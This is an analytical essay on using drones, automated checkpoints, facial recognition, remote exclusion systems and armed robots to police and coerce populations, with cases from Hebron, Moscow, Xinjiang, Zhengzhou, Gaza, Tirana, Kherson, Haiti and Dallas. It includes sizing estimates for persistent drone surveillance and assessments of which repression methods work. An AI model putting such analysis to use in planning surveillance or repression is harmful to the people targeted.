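Suppose a drone has 30 minutes of usable flight time and takes 45 minutes to recharge. If the round trip from its dock takes 5 minutes, it can watch for 25 minutes out of every 75, so three drones can keep one overhead around the clock. Constant coverage takes five drones if the round trip is 15 minutes, and eight if it is 20. A dock that swapped batteries in 5 minutes would cut the number to two with the 5-minute round trip. A drone powered through a cable could stay up much longer, but it couldn't follow anybody.

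One continuous watch provides one camera, which is enough for a square or the head of a march. If one drone can keep track of one square kilometre, which is optimistic where buildings hide the streets, a district of 10 square kilometres needs 10 watches, or 30 drones at three per watch. A city of 300 square kilometres needs 900 drones, or 1,125 if a fifth of the fleet is under repair at any time.

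A city needs far fewer drones to answer calls than to watch its whole area continuously. DroneXL's *Forsyth County Sheriff Builds First U.S. A2Z AirDock Drone Network* (2026) reports that, according to the manufacturer, three docks in a North Carolina county cover up to 200 square miles, or about 520 square kilometres. "Cover" means that a drone can reach any point in the area. Under the assumptions above, watching the whole area continuously would take more than 1,500 drones.

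Pilots may be harder to find than aircraft. Keeping one pilot on each of 300 watches around the clock, as with a guard post, would take more than 1,200 pilots, not counting those needed for drones in transit. A ruler who wanted to avoid relying on people who might refuse orders would therefore still depend on many of them. Having each pilot operate several drones at once could reduce the number needed far more than a better battery could. As of March 2026, 14 American agencies had waivers that allowed one pilot to do this.

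A government could watch only selected places, keeping cameras over 20 squares and junctions with 60 drones and about 84 pilots, and send other drones wherever trouble starts. It would then need another way to detect that trouble. American programmes rely on people who phone for help, but a hated government would need fixed cameras, phone data or informers instead. Weather also limits drone surveillance. The FAA's standard waiver requires three miles of visibility and a wide margin from clouds. A government could drop that rule, but its drones' cameras still couldn't see through fog.

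The American programmes have not tested permanent presence because their rules forbid it. Police in Chula Vista and Montgomery County say they don't use the drones for patrol or general surveillance, though Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024) notes that *Wired* found about one in ten Chula Vista flights had no link to a specific call. It is also unclear how much a permanently present drone would deter people. According to EFF, leaked San Francisco police footage showed that drones could film people for minutes without their noticing. Such footage helps identify someone, but a drone can only deter people on the spot if they notice it.

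### Permanent watch in Baltimore and Iran

Between May and October 2020, Baltimore had a contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems, fly up to three small crewed planes over the city by day and photograph about 90 percent of it every second. Flying high let a few planes cover most of the city, but each person appeared as little more than a dot. When a shooting or robbery occurred, analysts followed the dots to and from the scene until they passed a street camera or number-plate reader that could show who they were.

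The RAND Corporation's preliminary evaluation of the trial did not establish that the planes had helped police solve more crimes. Six months is a short time to measure that, and the planes did not fly at night, when many of the city's shootings happen. The trial provides even less evidence on whether the planes deter protest.

The city ended the programme in early 2021. That June a federal appeals court ruled by eight votes to seven that it probably violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, because the recordings let police reconstruct people's movements over many days without a warrant. The judges objected more to the stored record than to the flights. Drone footage can create the same kind of record, especially if software reads number plates from it, as EFF says Flock Safety's drones can. Courts that answer to a ruler would not stop police from keeping such a record.

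Elsewhere, police are moving towards using drones to manage crowds. In Britain the NPCC, the national council of police chiefs, includes public order management in its DFR trials. Videos from Shanghai's Covid lockdown in April 2022 show a drone with a loudspeaker telling residents on their balconies to stay inside. Residents were confined mainly by locked gates and neighbourhood staff, while the drone mostly broadcast instructions.

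Iran has gone further in using drones against ordinary disobedience. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities had deployed drones in Tehran and the south of the country to check whether women were wearing the compulsory headscarf. The drones were part of a system that included street cameras, facial recognition and a phone app called Nazer, which police and approved members of the public could use to report a car carrying an unveiled woman. The app texted the car's owner, and police could impound the car if the warnings had no effect.

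Like a speed camera, the system punishes the owner through the car, so one text message can replace a patrol. Somebody still has to seize the car if the owner ignores the message, and the system has less power over women who walk. Many women in Tehran continued to go without a headscarf in public through 2025. The government had already put a harsher dress law on hold in December 2024 because it feared that enforcement would set off new street protests, even though it had the cameras to find offenders.

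## Automated checkpoints, cameras and fixed guns

A state that makes people pass through enough automated gates can control much of their movement without any mobile robot. Gates run on mains power, and people have to come to them to get to work or to a shop, whereas a police drone has to fly to people and leave when its battery runs low.

### One passage through a gate

At an automated checkpoint, a camera or reader identifies each person who arrives by face, number plate, phone or card. Software looks the person up in a database, which may hold a permit, a travel ban or an arrest order. The gate then opens or stays shut. If the record shows that the person should be questioned or arrested, the software alerts somebody who can do that. The sequence can take a few seconds, and it needs human staff only after the alert.

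Checkpoint 56 is in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The Israeli army controls a part of the city called H2, where about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) draws on residents' accounts and soldiers' testimony to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group, to describe how Palestinians pass through the checkpoint. When a resident enters, cameras scan his face. A system called Red Wolf compares it with a database that contains only Palestinians, and a soldier sees the result on a computer. According to Jordan News, green means let him through, yellow means stop him for questioning and red means arrest him. If the result is green, he goes on to the exit turnstile, often without showing any document. If the software doesn't recognise his face, he may be turned back, and the soldier can enter his identity so that the system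 recognises him next time.

The Israeli military has not confirmed these details. It told reporters that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

Soldiers used to phone an operator in a "war room" to ask about a passer-by, who could wait a very long time for the answer. The software made that call unnecessary, but soldiers still staff the turnstiles, and Hebron has more staffed checkpoints than before. Amnesty International cites a UN count of 21 permanently staffed checkpoints in H2 in 2019, six of them with turnstiles, metal detectors and face recognition. *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (2026), a fact sheet from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, lists 34 staffed around the clock by December 2025. The violence since October 2023 probably explains most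 of the increase, but the cameras evidently did not enable the army to post fewer guards.

Arab News' *Israel further restricts Palestinian movement in Hebron with iron gate* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 soldiers protect the settlers in Hebron. That is roughly one soldier for every 33 Palestinians in H2, compared with about one police officer for every 420 residents in England and Wales.

Elsewhere in the West Bank, Israel relies heavily on physical barriers. Of the 925 obstacles that OCHA counted in December 2025, soldiers staffed 89 checkpoints permanently and another 218 some of the time. The other 618, two thirds of the total, were road gates, walls, trenches, earth mounds and roadblocks. A locked gate forces drivers to take another route even when nobody guards it, and TRT World reports that detours have turned some 20-minute journeys into more than an hour.

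But a locked gate keeps everybody out, so the army sends soldiers to let some people through and stop others. They often search cars even at gates that are officially open, according to CPT's *The gates at the entrances of West Bank cities* (2026). They also set up an average of 15 temporary checkpoints a week in 2025. Residents say that some gates already have cameras, so automation could take over more of this sorting.

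### Police who wait for the alert

Moscow's metro needs fewer people for each passenger it checks. The fare gates photograph everyone who walks through, and software compares each face with a database of wanted people. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* describes the case of Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had stood alone in a square with an anti-war poster. In May 2022, police stopped him after he entered a station on his way to a protest. They said the cameras had flagged him for his activism. They released him after a few hours, then detained him again that evening on his way home.

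Reuters interviewed 29 people with similar stories, who said officers had reached them within seconds or minutes. Police, not the gate, held people in these cases. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Camera shy* (2025) reports that police are on duty at every station.

The arrangement still saves the police a lot of work. In the earlier example of a banned march, the government had to send people to twenty addresses to fetch the organisers. Moscow's police can wait until an organiser takes the metro, and a few officers per station may be enough because the software identifies the passenger to stop. The rights group OVD-Info knows of at least 595 cases in which the authorities used face recognition against dissenters, including 141 in which they used it to detain people before they had done anything.

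It is hard to know how many others stayed away. Chernyshov did not give up at once. He handed out anti-war badges in June, and police detained him in the metro that month and again in August and September. They also went to his home twice to warn him, so the cameras were not enough to deter a determined opponent.

The system has grown since then. By 2024 Russia had more than a million surveillance cameras, around 230,000 of them in Moscow, according to EUAA's *Surveillance of the population*. Between August 2024 and March 2025 several other cities, including St Petersburg and Kazan, introduced the metro's payment by face. Moscow's police now use the cameras for the military draft as well. A lawyer quoted in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) says that enlistment offices flag men who appeal against their call-up as if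 they were draft dodgers. Police took one 19-year-old from the metro to a conscription centre that reportedly held about 20 others. (The cameras also make mistakes, and in 2022 they flagged a woman as a draftee, as Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) recounts.)

The Chinese region of Xinjiang went furthest in combining gates with arrests. Its Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects data from street checkpoints, petrol stations, the entrances of housing compounds and many other places, and alerts officials to people it marks as suspicious (Human Rights Watch, *China's Big Brother App*, 2019). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six surveillance and targeting systems, reports that simple rules determine who is detained, without machine-learning prediction.

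The platform was so effective because many people acted on its alerts. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in the year to July 2017, mostly for small new police stations on the streets. According to a leaked bulletin from June 2017, the IJOP flagged about 24,400 people in the south of the region in one week. Officials sent more than 15,000 of them to "re-education" camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. In the earlier formula for deterrence, i × f, this makes f, the chance that the state acts against somebody it has identified, about two thirds. The platform apparently also flagged the more than 2,000 people on a leaked list of detainees from Aksu prefecture, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020).

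Associated Press reporters who visited Xinjiang in 2021 found much less razor wire and fewer cameras on the streets, though people were still afraid. A regime may need fewer visible gates once it has imprisoned enough people to make the threat believable. Sania and colleagues list the IJOP among systems that are still expanding.

### Shutting people out from a distance

During the pandemic, people in China had to scan a code with their phones to enter a station, shop or office. An app then showed green, or red if the authorities thought they might be infected, and a red code barred them from public transport and nearly all public buildings. After four rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, customers planned a protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in June 2022, and their codes turned red.

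According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, an official investigation found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 were already in Zhengzhou. The other 871 had scanned the city's code from elsewhere in China, so they knew before they set out that the city was closed to them, and many presumably stayed at home without an officer having to turn them back.

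Removing the people who did arrive took much more work. *China's bank run victims planned to protest* (Gan, CNN) describes how Liu, a tech worker from Beijing, saw his code turn red at Zhengzhou station. Police escorted him to a quarantine hotel, where they and local officials guarded about 40 depositors overnight. The next day they escorted him to his train. He could not have left alone, because his red code also barred him from the station. Another depositor, a factory owner named Zhang, saw his red code at home but travelled anyway, and police took him from the station to a university library (*Fears of data abuse as Chinese health code turns red*, South China Morning Post).

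Investigators blamed two officials for deciding on the red codes and three for carrying out the decision. A ruler with such a system would need far fewer obedient people than it takes to form a cordon, but would also need the public to put up with it. In Zhengzhou, the codes turned green again within days, after an outcry in the press and online, and the city punished all five officials.

China abandoned health codes at the end of 2022, but governments still use databases to exclude people in similar ways. In autumn 2025 Moscow and three other Russian regions issued draft notices only in electronic form. A notice counts as delivered once it is online, and the recipient may not leave the country from then on. If he doesn't report for service, he can lose the right to drive, get a passport, take out a loan or buy and sell property, according to The Moscow Times. Chinese courts also restrict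 people who ignore judgments against them. By the end of 2018, official blacklists had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets and 5.5 million attempts to buy train tickets.

Like the account freezes in Ottawa, these penalties can be imposed without anyone going near the person. They work best on people with something to lose, and poorly on a young man with no car, savings or travel plans.

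A driving ban is different because the car still starts, so police have to notice the banned driver. Networks of number-plate readers make this easier. The American company Flock Safety has cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its network connects to state and national police databases, as Sania and colleagues report. The cameras read each passing plate and alert police to a match, but officers still have to find the car and stop it. Officers can also search past sightings. EFF found in 2025 that, over ten months, more than 50 American agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Officers must log a reason for each search, but Sania and colleagues note that the reasons are often too vague for an audit to catch abuse.

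Some vehicles can also be disabled remotely. By 2014 about two million American cars had a device that let the lender keep them from starting if the buyer missed a payment. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved them to Chechnya. The machines would not start there because somebody had locked them remotely, but the dealer did not get them back.

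### Who fires a fixed gun

A gate can also be armed. In 2010 South Korea tested the SGR-A1, a machine gun on a fixed mount, at the edge of the Demilitarized Zone that separates it from North Korea. The gun's cameras detect people approaching, its loudspeaker can broadcast a demand for a password, and it alerts an operator in a command post. The manufacturer and the government said that a person had to approve every shot, although the gun reportedly had an automatic mode.

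Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, originally built its Super aEgis II turret to fire by itself. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that all their customers had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake. The operator therefore has to enter a password to unlock the gun, then give a separate command to fire. Full automation was technically possible more than a decade ago, at least in an empty strip where anyone approaching is suspect. South Korea has a growing incentive to use full automation because its armed forces shrank by a fifth in six years, to about 450,000 people in 2025.

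Israel began installing remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza fence in about 2008. Soldiers in control rooms, many of them young women on national service, watched the camera feeds and could fire with a commander's approval. In 2022 the army mounted smaller turrets above a Hebron checkpoint and the nearby al-Aroub refugee camp. These fire less-lethal munitions (tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets). Software keeps the turret aimed at a moving target, but a soldier selects the target and fires.

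All these guns protect soldiers from stones and bullets, and one operator may be able to cover several posts. Operators in a control room can still refuse to fire, but this probably threatens a ruler less than soldiers refusing in the street. Unlike the mutinous soldiers in Madagascar, an operator who won't fire only leaves a vacancy, which a commander with one loyal replacement can fill within minutes.

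### When people ignore the gate

Even a harmless barrier stops most people. In New York, about 14 percent of subway riders entered without paying in spring 2024. Evasion had fallen to about 10 percent by the end of the year, after the transit authority altered turnstiles and posted guards, who could not arrest anybody, at some gates. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the guards. Fare-dodgers have little to gain or fear, but someone crossing a political barrier may care enough to take serious risks. OCHA records Israeli forces shooting towards or detaining Palestinians who tried to cross the West Bank barrier, reportedly to reach their jobs.

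An alarm is also of little use if the response fails. On 1 January 2022 a man climbed the southern fence of the DMZ. Cameras filmed him and a sensor set off the alarm, but the soldiers who came to look saw nothing unusual and left. The army took almost three hours to notice him inside the zone, and he crossed into North Korea.

The authorities in Henan twice used health codes as a remote gate. On 7 and 8 July 2022, more depositors found their codes had turned red (Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022)). Two days later, hundreds of people still gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou. Police forced them onto buses, and men in plain clothes beat them (Hong Kong Free Press' *China banks to repay some customers after mass protests* (2022)). One protester told Reuters that security staff outnumbered the crowd by three to one (AsiaNews'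 *Police in Zhengzhou beat up defrauded depositors demanding their savings*). The red codes may have kept the crowd small, but the government still mounted a large police operation. The next day it also promised to start repaying the smaller depositors.

Armies have a good reason to replace guards at gates, because the guards are themselves targets. In February 2025 a gunman surprised soldiers opening the Tayasir checkpoint in the northern West Bank, killing two and wounding eight (The Media Line). In Hebron, a driver accelerated towards paratroopers at a checkpoint, and they shot dead both him and an uninvolved cleaner (Ynet's *Palestinian terrorist, bystander killed in Hebron ramming attempt, IDF says*). A turret would have kept soldiers out of the car's path, but its operator would have had the same few seconds to distinguish the driver from the cleaner.

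Gates work better for confining a whole city than for finding one person in it. After another attack, in December 2025, the army shut the metal gates at Hebron's entrances, and soldiers searched the homes of the suspect's family (The Times of Israel's *Three soldiers injured in West Bank stabbing, ramming attacks; assailants killed*). After a shooting at a Hebron checkpoint injured five people in October 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered a lockdown of the West Bank (The National's *Netanyahu orders West Bank lockdown after Hebron checkpoint shooting*, 2026).

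The Gaza fence has faced both crowds and an army. Thousands of Palestinians demonstrated beside it almost every week from March 2018 until the end of 2019. Israeli soldiers, mainly snipers, killed more than 200 of them. The fence held, but people kept coming despite the fence and the shooting.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the camera towers, communications masts and remotely operated guns. Its fighters then broke through the fence in dozens of places with explosives and bulldozers. An unarmed crowd could hardly have done this, so the attack is better evidence about war than about policing. But the army had relied on the sensors and guns to give it time to respond, and had fewer than 800 soldiers stationed along the border that morning. Reinforcements took hours to reach some of the villages behind the fence.

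## Armed drones used on crowds and civilians

The Gaza fence was probably the first place where a state dropped tear gas on large crowds from drones. Israeli police and soldiers started doing this in March 2018, as the weekly demonstrations began. The drones could carry gas over the people at the front to the tents several hundred metres back, where families gathered. People ran when the canisters fell and came back when the air cleared. Some attacked the drones with kites and slingshots and brought a few down.

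The army relied mainly on snipers to keep the crowd in Gaza away from the fence, and even they did not end the protests. People who came back despite the snipers were unlikely to stay home for fear of tear gas from drones. Drones might move other crowds more easily.

### Farmers on the road to Delhi

On 13 February 2024 thousands of Indian farmers set out from Punjab for Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. Police in neighbouring Haryana had blocked the highway at Shambhu, on the state border, with concrete blocks, barbed wire and spikes. When the farmers tried to break through, the police fired tear gas at them and dropped it from drones, apparently for the first time in India. The farmers used masks and wet sacks against the gas and, like the Gazans, flew kites to snag the drones.

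Officials in Punjab complained that Haryana's drones were crossing into their state. The complaint suggests an advantage of drones for a police force, since Haryana's could reach people outside its officers' jurisdiction.

The barriers, and the more than 100 companies of police and paramilitary troops that Haryana had deployed, did more than the drones to keep the march from reaching Delhi. The farmers did not go home. They camped at Shambhu and at a second crossing, Khanauri, where a young farmer died of a head wound during clashes on 21 February. In December 2024, groups of about 100 tried three times to walk to Delhi. Police turned them back with tear gas each time, and they returned to the camps.

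Gas from the air did not clear the camps, which lasted 13 months. On 19 March 2025 Punjab's own police detained the farmers' leaders on their way back from a meeting with ministers, then went into both camps on foot, took hundreds of people away in buses and tore down the shelters with bulldozers. This took one evening, and the highway soon reopened. Punjab's government had tolerated the camps until then, so they ended because of a change in policy as well as in method.

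### Tirana on Independence Day

Albanian police used drones to drop tear gas on 28 November 2026, during a march in Tirana against Prime Minister Edi Rama. *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (Sula, 2026) reports that they had not done this before. An opinion column, *Shqipëria, vendi i parë në Evropë që thyen tabunë* (Burimi, 2026), claims that nobody in Europe had, but this is less certain.

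The first evidence that drones had dropped tear gas on protesters in Albania was video on social media. UNN's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026) dates the incident to 29 November and reports that there was still no official confirmation a day later. The best evidence is a letter from Albania's ombudsman, whose staff monitored the protest on 28 November. According to MCN TV's *Plumba gome dhe gaz në protestë, Avokati i Popullit i kërkon policisë* (2026), the letter lists tear gas dropped from drones among the kinds of force that the Tirana police have to account for, along with rubber bullets, gas cartridges and water cannon. The ombudsman asks for the time, the place, the order and the warning given for each, and asks who was in the chain of command. The office plans to report to parliament in December.

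The march in Tirana began peacefully, but small groups of masked demonstrators broke away to smash ministry windows, and police responded with gas and water cannon, according to the Associated Press report *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* (ABC News, 2026). The fighting lasted ten hours, according to DTT-NET's *Dozens injured in Albania capital* (2026). At five in the afternoon, drones were dropping gas on protesters who were still in the city's main square (24 Orë, *Tymi mbulon sheshin "Skënderbej", policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët*, 2026).

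Thousands came back the next day. Police again used tear gas, water and rubber bullets, according to *Violence Erupts in Albania on 2nd Day of Anti-Government Protests* (2026), a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu. The report does not mention drones on either day, which suggests that they made little difference to the outcome. Protesters tried to reach Rama's office on the Saturday, and police on the ground pushed them away. 24 Orë's *Shikoni pamjet* (2026) puts the number of officers on duty that day at nearly 2,000, though the site is hostile to the government and the figure may be rough.

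Health officials counted more than 60 injured on Saturday and another 12 on Sunday. Rubber bullets caused many of Saturday's injuries. Four protesters told the ombudsman's monitors in hospital that rubber bullets had hit them, one in the eye. One of the four said that a gas cartridge fired from close range had also hit him in the forehead. None of these injuries came from a drone. A police force could reasonably argue that a drone operator who is in no danger is less likely to fire into somebody's face than an officer with stones flying at him. But drones bring their own risks. An Albanian police drone had fallen on protesters outside Rama's office by the end of October, according to 24 Orë's *Droni i Policisë së Shtetit bie mbi protestuesit te Kryeministria* (2026).

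The drones flew above large human forces, which held the fence in Gaza, the road at Shambhu and the office in Tirana. Tear gas makes an area unbearable for some minutes, so people who can retreat one street lose very little by waiting to return. Gas dropped from above also directs a crowd less well than a line of police does, because a line pushes from one side and leaves the other open, while a canister in the middle of a crowd sends people in every direction. In a closed space that could kill people, as the gas in Kanjuruhan stadium did.

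### Explosives over Kherson

Russian troops held the city of Kherson, in southern Ukraine, from March to November 2022 and withdrew across the river Dnipro. Since July 2024 their drone crews have attacked civilians on the Ukrainian-held bank with drones that explode on impact or drop grenades. The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that the crews had hit ambulances and people on foot, on bicycles and at bus stops. The crews steer by live video, so they could see whom they were attacking. The commission concluded that the crews were committing murder as a crime against humanity. By its next report, in October 2025, drones had killed more than 200 civilians and injured about 2,000 along some 300 kilometres of the river.

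These deaths are a small part of the war's civilian toll, but the attacks had a large effect on daily life because anyone outdoors could be attacked. Russian Telegram channels posted footage of the strikes, told residents to leave and announced that any vehicle on certain roads was a target. Thousands left, and in October the commission added forcible transfer of population to its findings. Kherson had nearly 300,000 inhabitants before the war and perhaps 65,000 in 2025, but most of those who left had gone earlier, because of the occupation, the shelling and the 2023 flood. The drones seem to have emptied some neighbourhoods near the river and frightened people in the rest of the city.

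Residents who stayed learned to go out in fog or rain and to drive under nets the authorities hung over main roads. They did not start taking orders from Russia. Ukrainian officials continued to govern the city, and Ukrainian buses still operated there.

Russia doesn't appear to have asked the residents for anything except to leave, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of drones. A better comparison is with what Russia did when its soldiers occupied the same city. In March 2022 residents held rallies against the occupation in the central square, sometimes in front of armoured vehicles. Soldiers broke up the rallies with stun grenades, tear gas and gunfire, and then abducted activists from their homes. By May the rallies had stopped. The occupiers then introduced the rouble, handed out Russian passports and, in September, staged a referendum in which armed men accompanied the ballot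 boxes from door to door.

None of this made the occupation secure, and partisans killed several collaborators. But the soldiers got people to open their doors and mark ballots. The drones have not been used to attempt this, and they could hardly have done it alone, because someone had to carry the ballot box.

### Killing the people in charge

Gangs controlled up to 90 percent of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, in 2025, and that March a task force under the prime minister began attacking them with small drones carrying explosives. Vectus Global, a company owned by Erik Prince, the founder of the American security firm Blackwater, helped run the campaign. Human Rights Watch counted 1,243 deaths in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026. At least 60 of the dead, including 17 children, were reportedly not gang members. At least eight of the children died on 20 September 2025 in the Simon Pelé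 district, where a gang leader was giving out presents for his birthday.

The true number of civilian deaths may be higher, because it is hard to tell afterwards who belonged to a gang. Many residents of a gang's territory pay the gang, run errands for it or have relatives in it.

The strikes drove some gang leaders into hiding, and police reopened some roads. These were useful gains for a government that had been losing ground for years, but the gangs still held most of the capital at the end of 2025. They hold a district by keeping armed young men there to staff roadblocks, collect tolls and punish people who talk to the police. Drone strikes can kill these men, but they leave nobody to hold the district, and the gang can recruit replacements. The UN Security Council apparently drew a similar conclusion. In September 2025, six months into the campaign, it approved a Gang Suppression Force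 of up to 5,550 people to replace a smaller Kenyan-led mission.

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021. Within a few months, soldiers and police had ended the mass marches in the cities by shooting hundreds of people and arresting thousands. Many protesters then took up arms in the countryside, where the army had fewer troops and turned to aircraft. In April 2023 it bombed the opening of an opposition office in the village of Pazigyi, killing more than 150 people. It later added drones and paramotors, which are motorized paragliders flown by a pilot. On 6 October 2025, bombs dropped from a paramotor killed at least 24 people at an evening gathering in Chaung-U township, where villagers were marking a festival and protesting against conscription.

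These attacks drove people into the forests and across borders, but they didn't restore the army's rule. A study for the BBC at the end of 2024 found that the army fully controlled only 21 percent of the country. The army did much better in 2025, when it retook several towns in the north-east. By then it had more drones, but it had also conscripted tens of thousands of men since the previous year, and China was pressing the rebels to stop. The army held an election that winter, mainly where it had troops, and held no vote in about a fifth of the townships.

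The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army, besieged the city of El Fasher for about 18 months and built an earth wall around it. Residents risked starvation, but fear could not even empty the city, because people who tried to leave risked being shot at the wall. On 19 September 2025, an RSF drone hit a mosque during morning prayers and killed more than 70 people. The city did not surrender, and fell five weeks later only when RSF fighters entered on foot and in pick-up trucks and killed thousands of people.

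### Emptying a place and governing it

To empty a place, an attacker only has to make staying more dangerous than leaving. He doesn't need to know who anyone is, because killing the wrong person frightens the neighbours just as much. Governing the people who stay is harder because he wants particular things from them, such as taxes, recruits, a neighbour's name or work at the port. He has to tell who complies and leave those people alone. The attacks on a bus stop in Kherson and a mosque in El Fasher gave people no reason to obey, because no behaviour kept anyone there safe.

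A ruler usually wants a city's people to stay, because an empty capital produces no tax revenue and its port doesn't work. Some rulers might accept an empty district, though, if the people who lived there had rebelled. Those rulers could take Kherson as evidence that drone attacks can drive residents out.

Asaro holds the opposing view, that fear alone is often enough. The drone cases do not refute him, for two reasons. First, when deterrence works, there is no crowd to count, so a list of crowds that came back includes only the times fear failed. A tear-gas drone over Tirana may have kept thousands of more timid people at home without anyone knowing. Second, the governments with the best administration used only gas, while the forces that killed with drones mostly had no administration in the places they attacked. No government that already ran a city has yet told its people exactly what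 it wanted, used drones to kill those who refused, and reliably spared everyone else.

When crowds did not come back, soldiers or police on foot had usually confronted them. Soldiers with guns ended the rallies in Kherson in 2022 and the marches in Myanmar in 2021, and police with buses cleared the farmers' camps. In each case they arrested people as well as frightening them. But soldiers also killed many more people in Myanmar than tear gas ever has, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the arrests from that of the deaths. If the effect came mostly from the deaths, drones could do the killing instead.

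Probably the best precedent for Asaro's view is Britain's use of aircraft to control Iraq in the 1920s. After a revolt there in 1920, Britain could not afford enough troops to hold the country, and in 1922 it gave the Royal Air Force command. Aircraft dropped leaflets or officials sent messages ordering a tribe to meet demands such as paying its taxes, giving up its rifles or sending in its sheikhs. If the tribe refused, aircraft bombed its villages and herds until it gave in. The demands were clear, a tribe that met them was generally safe, and many tribes complied. Britain withdrew most of its troops and saved a great deal of money.

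But the aircraft worked alongside people on the ground. British intelligence officers lived in the districts to find out which tribe had done what, and local levies and police went in afterwards to collect the taxes and rifles. Sensors and software could now do much of the officers' work. Someone would still have to collect the taxes and rifles in person, unless the government wanted only what people could bring to it or pay by phone.

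## Dallas, San Francisco and the rules on arming police robots

No American police force appears to have used a drone as a weapon, although the equipment exists, as with the tear-gas drones in India and Albania. American police are known to have killed someone with a robot only once, in Dallas in 2016, and that robot was not designed as a weapon.

### The standoff in Dallas

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police officers as a rally against police shootings was ending in downtown Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine more, along with two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). After a 45-minute gun battle he barricaded himself on the second floor of a community college, and police spent about two hours trying to talk him out. The negotiators were at the other end of a 44-foot hallway,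 where investigators later found 118 shell casings (CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*). Johnson told them that he wanted to kill more officers and had planted bombs in the area.

The police chief, David Brown, asked his tactical team for a plan that would keep officers out of the line of fire. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) reports that they came up with one in 15 or 20 minutes. The team attached an explosive charge to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to a wall with Johnson on the other side, and set off the charge, killing him. Brown made the final decision himself, and said that Sunday he would do it again in the same circumstances, according to The Washington Times (2016).

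The robot weighed 790 pounds and had cost $151,000, and the explosion caused only minor damage to its arm. The department's training material for it was seven slides from 2003 that contained nothing about using it as a weapon, according to MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*.

People made every decision in Dallas. They negotiated, devised and approved the plan, steered the robot and detonated the charge. Pete Blair, who runs a police training centre at Texas State University, said the usual chain of command still applied (Halcli and Frazee, 2016, *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say*). When a police sniper fires, he said, the officer is responsible for the shot and the commander for the order.

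A grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018. Until then, the authorities had refused reporters' requests for records, including transcripts of the negotiations, citing the open investigation. As a result, most of what the public knows about the police chief's decision comes from the chief himself.

The Dallas case supports the claim that cheap machines could be enough, at least for one task. A slow, remotely driven machine with no weapon of its own killed an armed man officers didn't dare approach. But armed officers kept Johnson cornered while the team prepared. The robot also couldn't have handcuffed him and led him out, so once Brown had ruled out sending officers in, he could only wait, keep talking or kill Johnson.

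### San Francisco votes twice

San Francisco's police had owned ground robots for more than a decade without a written rule on whether they could use them to kill. A 2021 California law, AB 481, forced them to write one. The law lists types of military-style equipment, including remotely piloted ground and air vehicles, and requires police to get their elected governing body's approval for a public policy on using it. That body may approve equipment only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) sets out these requirements and records the votes that followed.

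On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors considered a draft police policy that let robots use deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed any other option. An assistant chief gave the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas as an example of when police might need to use a robot this way (Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022)). The supervisors added that officers must first try or consider other kinds of force and ways of calming the situation, and that only three senior officials could authorise the use of a robot to kill. The board then passed the policy by eight votes to three.

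The San Francisco Police Department said in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no plans to put guns on robots. But it wanted to be able to send a robot with an explosive charge to breach a building or to incapacitate or disorient a violent person inside.

Protesters gathered outside City Hall the following Monday, and some supervisors said the public had not had enough time to discuss the policy. On Tuesday 6 December the board voted eight to three to replace the disputed passage with one sentence: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Five supervisors had changed sides within a week. The board then passed the amended policy unanimously, and gave it final approval on 13 December with one vote against. *In reversal, San Francisco bans police from using robots with lethal force* (Crowe, 2022) reports that the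 board also sent the question of deadly force back to a committee, which could have revived the option. The ban was still in the *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* on the San Francisco Police Department's website in 2026.

The ban applies only to ground robots and does not mention less-lethal force, so its wording does not stop police from sending in a robot with pepper spray. Police may still use robots to breach doors and to help arrest suspects or carry out warrants. The explosive charge is a borderline case, because the department's 2022 statement classed it as an "intermediate" force option that counted as a higher level only if it seriously injured or killed someone. Police could therefore argue that a charge meant to stun is not a deadly force option, although that would be hard to defend after a death.

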